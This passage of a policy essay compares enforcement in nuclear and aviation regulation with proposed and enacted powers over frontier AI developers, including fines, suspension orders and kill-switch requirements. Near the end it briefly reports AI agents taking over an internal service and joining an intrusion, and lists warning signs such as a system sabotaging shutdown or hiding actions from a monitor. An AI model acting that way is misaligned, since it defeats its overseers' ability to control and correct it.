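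The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by pointing to better plant performance and to inspections that took many hours but found little. Some inspections probably were wasteful, but a plant may have few faults partly because its staff expect an inspector. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant for safety. The NRC also changed how it grades findings so that it will record fewer minor ones. A fall in recorded findings after 2026 will therefore be poor evidence that plants have become safer.

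### Shutdown orders and prosecutions

On 24 March 1987, the NRC heard that control room operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later, it ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor within 36 hours. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators and supervisors had at times slept or been inattentive over at least five months, particularly at night. Managers either knew and condoned it or should have known.

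The NRC issued the Peach Bottom order without waiting for an accident. Its stated reason, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, was that it "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The order shows that a regulator can act on a broad standard, though this one requires adequate protection and does not rank safety above other goals. The NRC also supported its judgement with specific findings and the plant's enforcement history. NRC records show two fines in the previous ten months, one for withdrawing control rods in the wrong order and one over the dismissal of an employee engaged in legally protected activities.

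The plant stayed shut for two years. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC also proposed fining the company that record amount and 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the company's fine was less than two days of such a reactor's revenue. The shutdown cost the company far more in lost production, which gave it a strong reason to satisfy the NRC. The commission voted 3–0 to let the plant reopen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

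ONR has similar powers in Britain. It can direct a company to shut down an operation, or require the company to get ONR's consent before a particular activity goes ahead. An improvement notice gives a company a deadline to correct a breach, and a prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious injury. Companies can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal. Contractors can face enforcement too. Gordons LLP's *Fire enforcement notices served on nuclear contractors* (2026) describes action against five organisations at the Hinkley Point C building site, where ONR had found too few emergency exits and combustible material piled up in a staircase.

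The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can prosecute serious breaches. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which manages Britain's largest store of nuclear waste, £332,500 for poor computer security. Between 2019 and 2023 the company had failed to meet the standards in its own approved security plan, according to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). The BBC's *Sellafield fined for cyber security breaches* reports that the company pleaded guilty and that ONR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

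The case arose under security regulations, not a safety licence condition, but it shows how a company's own plan becomes enforceable once a regulator has approved it. The fine probably had little effect because Sellafield Ltd spends more than £2 billion a year and belongs to a government agency, so most of the penalty moved from one public account to another. The embarrassment of a conviction may have mattered more.

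### Certificates, directives and groundings

The FAA requires separate certificates for aircraft designs, factories, finished aircraft and airlines, so it can act against whichever one is at fault. For example, a badly run airline can lose its certificate while other airlines keep flying the same aircraft model.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive requires a specific inspection, repair or change of procedure, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying. The FAA issues hundreds of directives each year, most of them for little-publicized faults such as a cracked bracket.

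#### The 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019

Nine days after the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions for pilots facing a false sensor reading. It did not ground the 737 MAX, whose MCAS software relied on a single sensor. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life of roughly 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

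After Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, the FAA waited for evidence that the Boeing 737 MAX was dangerous before grounding it, while other regulators grounded it until it was shown to be safe. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for a grounding on 12 March, but ordered one on 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the crash to that of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018.

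The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under its general power to issue emergency safety orders, so it did not need to show that Boeing had broken a particular rule or put profit first. The grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA allowed flights to resume once airlines had installed the new software, separated some wiring and retrained their pilots. It had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing a certificate for each new MAX.

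#### The production limit of 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with similar panels until airlines had inspected them.

Inspections could lead to repairs on those aircraft but could not correct the problems in the factory, so the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It also audited the production line, where Boeing reportedly failed 33 of 89 checks. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42.

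Those four extra aircraft a month, or 48 a year, would bring in $2.4 billion at $50 million each. That is several hundred times the $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025 for quality and safety violations. A production limit also targets the likely cause of the problem, because rushed production leads to more mistakes. For more than a year, though, the limit restricted Boeing less than it appeared to, because the company's own difficulties, including a strike, kept output below 38 a month until about May 2025.

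### When the manufacturer does the checking

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's own employees. Under the system in force at Boeing since 2009, the company selected and paid these employees. About 1,500 of them worked on the FAA's behalf while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the company.

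The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and many certification tasks are routine. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Airliners also became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated this work.

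The 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of this delegation. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA. Boeing made the software much more powerful at low speeds during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. FAA engineers have no reason to take a decision back from a company if they do not know that the system has changed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who did delegated work perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

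Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do delegated work on large aircraft, and can fine manufacturers whose managers interfere with them. Before delegating certain critical safety decisions, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.

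The Act addresses the known failures directly, but the employees still work for Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but managers could still influence these employees' pay and their chances of being laid off. The missing bolts were a factory fault, so they provide little evidence about whether the design reforms worked, but they do show that a company under intense scrutiny for one kind of failure can overlook another.

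### The regulator's own mission

A regulator can also face a conflict between safety and growth. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, and critics accused it of being too lenient with the industry it was trying to build. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over research and promotion.

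The FAA kept a similar dual role for longer. After the ValuJet crash of 1996, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote civil aviation and told its head to consider safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. But the legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only to correct a public perception of conflict. The FAA must still encourage "the development of civil aeronautics". Changing the mission was useful, but it did not prevent the FAA from developing a close relationship with Boeing.

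Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission concluded that the regulators had come to serve the industry's interests. In 2012, Japan replaced the agency with one outside that ministry.

Britain recently moved a little in the other direction. ONR (2026) announced that its sponsorship would transfer on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department, which wants new reactors and is responsible for building them. The change may make little practical difference, because ONR remains a separate body with its own legal powers and the energy department already handled nuclear safety policy. But it does give that department a closer relationship with the regulator that can delay its reactors.

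#### Institutions as layers

Separating two agencies does not help if they share the same false belief. After Fukushima, an expert group applied defence in depth to institutions in the IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, known as INSAG-27. It describes three layers that should be strong and independent of each other:

- **The industry** has the main responsibility for safety. Its internal checks include the operator's own safety staff, reviews by other companies and international reviews.
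- **The regulator** oversees the operator and can stop its work. It needs enough expertise to challenge the company and must accept challenges itself.
- **Stakeholders**, including workers, neighbours, journalists and parliament, can question both and press for reform.

Government sets the legal framework for all three. It must keep the regulator free of improper influence and give the public enough information to ask useful questions.

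The group wants to prevent several institutions from failing for the same reason. Japan had an experienced industry, a regulator and visits from international reviewers, including a 2007 mission that examined its regulatory system. But companies and officials all assumed that the country's plants were safe, so they did not challenge each other enough. Adding another reviewer who made the same assumption would have done little to help.

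INSAG-27 also recommends that a company's board put its nuclear safety responsibilities "before profits and share value", and that the operator's internal safety staff have their own route to the chief executive, and perhaps to the board. These recommendations are not binding, but they give a regulator specific things to look for when it doubts a company's priorities.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

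American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another. Teams that include experts from other companies visit each plant about every two years. They watch staff at work, interview them and compare the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then grades the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with those of their peers, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs.

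INPO cannot shut down a reactor, but it can embarrass the people who run one. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In early 1988, after INPO sent Philadelphia Electric's board a severe report, the company's president resigned and its chairman retired. But INPO had been reviewing the plant for years without stopping operators from sleeping on duty, and its criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

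The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year, and American reactors now produce more than 90 per cent of their maximum output, up from less than 60 per cent then. David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits INPO in the Los Angeles Times with improving safety and economic performance. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained decades of experience, and these figures cannot separate the three effects.

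INPO keeps its detailed reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, which makes it hard for the public to judge the reviewers. INSAG-27 warns that people may see peer reviewers as part of the industry and therefore not truly independent. Peer review can still inform a regulator without replacing it. The NRC considers INPO's conclusions in its yearly assessments, partly to check its own work, but leaves them out of its letters to companies.

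### Suing the directors

Company law also puts pressure on directors. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The shareholders have to show bad faith, which usually means that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or set one up and ignored its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and never received serious warnings that had reached managers. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell was subject to government food rules and inspections. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not show any effort by the board itself to oversee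 food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Shareholders alleged that before the MAX crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. They also alleged that directors treated the Lion Air crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem. The court allowed the case to continue, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

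Neither court found the directors liable. Both only refused to dismiss the claims before trial. The payment went to the company, not to the families of the people killed, because shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The duty mainly concerns process, so a board that receives regular safety reports, discusses them in good faith and still makes a poor decision will usually escape liability. Directors have a strong reason to ask about safety after these cases, but little guidance on how much of it to demand.

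### Do these tools work, and whom do regulators serve?

Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of regulators, so some of the best evidence about inspections comes from ordinary workplaces. In a 2012 paper, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied Californian workplaces that officials had chosen at random for safety inspections. Injury rates fell by about 9 per cent compared with similar uninspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. This is good evidence that inspections can change behaviour, but weaker evidence on whether they prevent rare disasters, where an inspector may have to notice a danger that has never hurt anyone.

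The main objection to relying on a regulator is capture, which happens when the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company may gain millions from one lenient decision, while each member of the public bears only a tiny part of the risk and has little reason to follow the details. Regulators also depend on the industry for information, and some of their staff later take jobs in it.

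Davis-Besse shows how hard capture is to prove. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants with similar reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year. Staff prepared an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but then let it run for about six more weeks. Workers found the hole in the reactor lid after it shut. ENR reported that the NRC's inspector general blamed the delay largely on staff concern about the owner's finances. The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this, and NRC (2003) called the inspector general's report "seriously inaccurate and misleading". The NRC argued that preparing an order it later found unnecessary was prudent, not improper. (Meserve later chaired the group that wrote INSAG-27.)

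NRC staff gave the company extra time while relying heavily on what it told them about its inspections, even if their reasons were purely technical. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, urged the NRC to address its weaknesses more aggressively. In 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine for the company, which had given it inaccurate information.

Restricting a regulator's discretion and publishing its decisions is therefore a better response to capture than leaving safety to the industry, which has a stronger form of the same conflict of interest. Fixed responses like the NRC's columns help because officials have to justify departing from them. Regulators should also have to justify letting a plant run past a deadline. If they had to publish their technical reasons first, outside engineers could challenge those reasons while the reactor was still operating.

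## How safety duties on AI developers would be enforced

Developers don't need a licence to train a frontier model in the United States or the European Union, so governments there cannot suspend a developer's licence as a nuclear regulator can. They must rely on fines or on orders against a particular model. California and New York chose fines. The European Commission can both impose fines and restrict a model, and several proposals in Congress would give the federal government a similar power to restrict models. The proposals differ on who should hold that power and how near a disaster must be before it can be used.

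### Powers already in force

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

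An attorney general has to learn of a violation before suing over it. SB 53 therefore protects certain safety staff who report violations and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit, which may uncover a broken promise that no employee has reported.

The European Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93, which does not require a disaster to be imminent, lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

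Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deliberate or negligent breach. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

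No fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for these models appears to have become public by December 2026. Federal officials took the most forceful action of the year in June, when they made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models, though they had no frontier AI statute to rely on. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

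### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, purposes or means of access.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination by the Secretary. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. The following timetable, based on the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, assumes both sides use nearly all the time they have.

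| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | The developer requests a hearing, on the last day it can do so |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the matter after the hearing |
| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, with a written finding and reasons |
| 132 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding |

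Without a final order, the provisional order would lapse within 45 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the decision. Each order must state what would end it. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The order also covers modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned copies, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could retrain a suspended model slightly and release it under a new name.

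A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The model stays suspended in the meantime unless the court decides otherwise. The court can set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so a judge who would have weighed the evidence differently may still have to uphold it. Either side can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

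Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer may lose 45 days of business without getting ordinary court review. The bill limits this risk by barring the Secretary from issuing another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Congress could remove the remaining risk by letting courts review lapsed orders.

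Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. If a developer earning $50 million a day from a model ignored an order for 42 days, it would earn $2.1 billion and owe at most $420 million for a single continuing violation. The fine alone would be a poor deterrent. However, a court must order compliance once the government proves a violation, and anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to do so, faces up to 10 years in prison, which an executive would probably take more seriously than the fine.

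The bill also has penalties for ordinary breaches. A developer that departs from its own framework could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and the US attorney general, or any state attorney general who joins the scheme, could ask a court to make it comply. Large developers would have to register every year, but Commerce could not refuse registration on the ground that a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day.

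The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Lori Trahan's reported rewrite may change these steps and penalties.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. To have a model suspended under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

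Both bills would prevent other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model on these grounds. The main difference is that the model would stop running under the FRONTIER Act while the developer argues for its return, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would keep running until Commerce convinces a judge to stop it.

Critics of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, identified two main weaknesses compared with the FRONTIER Act. Models would be harder to block, and outside evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or common standards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

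Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft would forbid developers from making payment depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Licensing gives evaluators a reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence for being too lenient. Licensing matters even more under the FRONTIER Act, which would make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

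According to CNA, Bullock otherwise called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered, though he still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected its published Advanced AI Framework and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". But the draft departs from the framework by requiring an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, whereas the framework suggested that an agency could act on a "significant" one.

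By 20 October, Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". That change would not address the criticism of self-certified evaluators or of the need for a judge.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

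Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a graduated response in which the developer carries out each government order. The government would not have a switch of its own. The developer might first have to block some users, reduce the model's computing power or disable one ability. A full shutdown would be for more severe or urgent cases. Developers could also have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the harm to a hospital or power company that relies on the model. Officials could check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

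The Secretary could act on some warning signs before any great harm occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The Secretary could also act if unintended conduct caused 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The FRONTIER Act sets these thresholds at 50 deaths and $1 billion.

However, the bill covers only systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It also applies only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model would therefore seem to fall outside the bill, even though the July breach happened during OpenAI's internal testing. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

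Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told the magazine that such a law would be very unlikely to help officials stop a cyber intrusion quickly enough. He also feared a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and then stop competing to be safer.

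Developers could use the shutdown controls without waiting for a federal order, which Thierer is probably right to say would often arrive too late. OpenAI had not finished building such controls by August 2026, so competition had not yet produced them even at a leading developer. The bill's requirement to build the controls is more useful than its emergency power, and Congress could pass the requirement alone.

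No AI safety bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Congress then left Washington until after the November elections.

### The Senate negotiations

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would give developers a duty of care to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The bill would also let the government block some unsafe releases and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

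Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could also ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. Unlike an ordinary duty of care, this version would let an official question the developer before anyone is harmed, so it could work more like a British safety case. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as reasonable, which the negotiators had not settled publicly.

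They had published no text by 14 September, when Stan described a continuing dispute over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on the subject before the August recess and said another was possible. The White House may be a bigger obstacle. President Trump said that month that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

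### One skipped safeguard

Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion promises in its framework that a separate team will check the network before every hacking test. For 60 days from 1 February 2027, managers skip the checks to save time. The network happens to be secure, no model escapes and nobody is harmed. An employee reports the skipped checks in June.

For the bills, the table assumes that Congress had enacted them early enough for their duties to apply.

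| Law or proposal | Who could act | When | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | After learning of the breach | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | After learning of the breach | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | After an investigation and the developer's reply | $1.2 billion |
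| FRONTIER Act | US attorney general or a participating state's | After learning of the breach | $60 million for one continuing violation |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, through a judge | Only if the risk became imminent | No suspension in this case |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal government | Only if the check formed part of the shutdown controls | $120 million |
| Senate draft | Commerce | When it asked for proof of reasonable care | Undecided |

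An auditor under Illinois's SB 315 might have found the breach before June by comparing the framework with the company's test records. The EU fine applies only if the skipped check also breaches the AI Act, because the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Commission would probably fine the developer far less than the maximum for a breach that caused no harm.

Fines like California's may be too low to change the managers' decision. Suppose skipping the check saves the company $5 million and the chance that anyone finds out is 20 per cent. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost is only $200,000. The fine would have to exceed $25 million for skipping the check to lose the company money on average. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty could reach that level, and so could a European fine of about 2 per cent of the maximum.

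The total penalty under SB 53 might be larger if a court treated each test as a separate violation, up to a maximum of $25 million for 25 tests. A published finding would also embarrass the company and help victims of a later accident show that it had been careless before. Even so, a legislature that wants developers to keep their promises should not let the penalty depend on how a judge counts violations.

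None of the American powers to stop a model would clearly apply here. If an NRC inspector found that a nuclear plant had skipped a required check for two months, the agency could act on the lapse without showing that an accident was near. For AI, the closest equivalent is a court order to comply, available under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary enforcement rules. A judge could use such an order to make the developer restore the check before its next hacking test.

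### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work alongside a testing team could notice a skipped check within days, much sooner than a yearly auditor would. They would work on site like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but with much less power.

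Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to give its resident NRC inspectors immediate access comparable to that of its own staff, and forbid employees to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The company pays fees to the NRC but cannot choose the inspectors or remove them for findings it dislikes. Inspectors do not normally shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can act on their reports.

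An embedded evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the developer, who can limit which systems the evaluator sees, what the evaluator publishes or how long the arrangement lasts. The agreed scope of METR's investigation, for example, left out OpenAI's safeguards. If an evaluator finds a skipped check and the developer refuses to restore it, the evaluator may be able to do little more than resign or complain publicly.

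The pledges are still useful because evaluators can start work without waiting for Congress, and early experience could show what access they need. Congress could later give evaluators three of the inspectors' protections: a legal right of access, a duty to report serious problems directly to the government, and protection against removal for doing so. The FRONTIER Act already gives its licensed verifiers much of this access, since they could request access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

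The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, use outside auditors and give a board committee responsibility for oversight. In the example, the auditor could tell the board about the skipped check, but the government could not fine the developer for breaking the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and advertising a safety pledge and then breaking it could count as deception.

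An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests. Agencies have up to 30 days to test a model before outside organisations receive it, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. The tests could give officials early warning of a dangerous ability, but developers may decline to take part, so officials will learn least from those that have something to hide.

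### Should federal law replace state law?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws that impose such duties. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as consumer protection laws.

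Supporters of federal preemption want developers to follow one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that could put America behind China, as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules could in effect apply nationwide. Conflicting tests or reporting deadlines would also take staff away from safety work.

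The opponents include the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They were responding to an earlier House draft from June 2026, which would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models. ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that states had served as a backstop while Congress stalled. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to relying on a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

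The argument that state laws create a patchwork of conflicting rules is weaker for catastrophic risk than for AI in general. Only a few companies train frontier models, and New York amended its act to resemble California's. Developers do not yet face fifty incompatible laws, though that would be a problem. The state laws are also the only American statutes that require developers to keep their own safety promises.

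The Trump administration has also tried to discourage state laws without going through Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. If a state gives up its law under this pressure, no federal safety duty replaces it, whereas the FRONTIER Act at least offers a replacement.

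The timing of that replacement needs correction. The bill's section on state laws has no delayed starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish and follow their federal frameworks. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the skipped check in February might escape enforcement, because the state could no longer enforce its law and the federal duty would not have begun. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but Congress should not leave this to litigation. It could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

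The June draft's freeze on state laws would also have ended after three years, along with its federal transparency and audit rules, unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act's section on state laws has no expiry date. An expiry date would give Congress a reason to check whether the federal regulator was doing its job, though developers might have to change systems again if the rules lapsed.

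Shared enforcement is one of the better parts of the bill because state attorneys general could receive reports and sue developers under the federal rules, so a lenient federal administration could not prevent all enforcement. The US attorney general could still take priority over a state's suit by bringing the same case, but the state that had wanted to sue would at least notice if the federal case were weak.

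### Who should be able to stop a model, and when?

Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes its preference for a judge easier to understand. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June. Even if officials had good reasons for both decisions, a company in that position has reason to worry that the government could use a safety power to punish critics or help competitors. The public has reason to worry too, because developers may hide problems from a government they do not trust.

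The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by setting short deadlines and requiring written reasons and notice to Congress within three days of an order. But the decision belongs to one political appointee, the Secretary, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule them. Publishing the Under Secretary's advice, with any sensitive details removed, would make a politically motivated decision easier to detect.

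Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. Requiring a judge therefore need not cause much delay, which is the main objection to it. Commerce would still need evidence ready for a judge who may know little about AI, and a company with excellent lawyers could dispute every technical point while the model kept running.

A workable compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge to approve the order within, say, seven days. The public would be protected during that week, and if the order was unjustified, the developer would lose a week of business instead of up to 45 days.

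Neither approach would have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. A Secretary or judge could not have acted on what OpenAI did not know. An official might have helped on 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, but only if OpenAI had reported it promptly and the official had the power to act on a warning sign.

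It is unclear how early the Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. Read literally, these definitions cover a risk that exists now, even if the disaster itself may be years away. A model with a lasting 1 in 20 chance of helping to kill thousands of people would qualify. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require evidence that a disaster was close. Congress should choose between these readings, because under the second the Secretary might have to wait until somebody was about to use the model in an attack.

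A high threshold protects developers from officials who treat every new model as a potential catastrophe. It makes sense for an order that shuts down a product millions of people use, but much less for an order to pause one internal test, which causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Aviation and nuclear regulators can match the order to the problem, as the FAA did when it limited Boeing's production instead of closing the factory.

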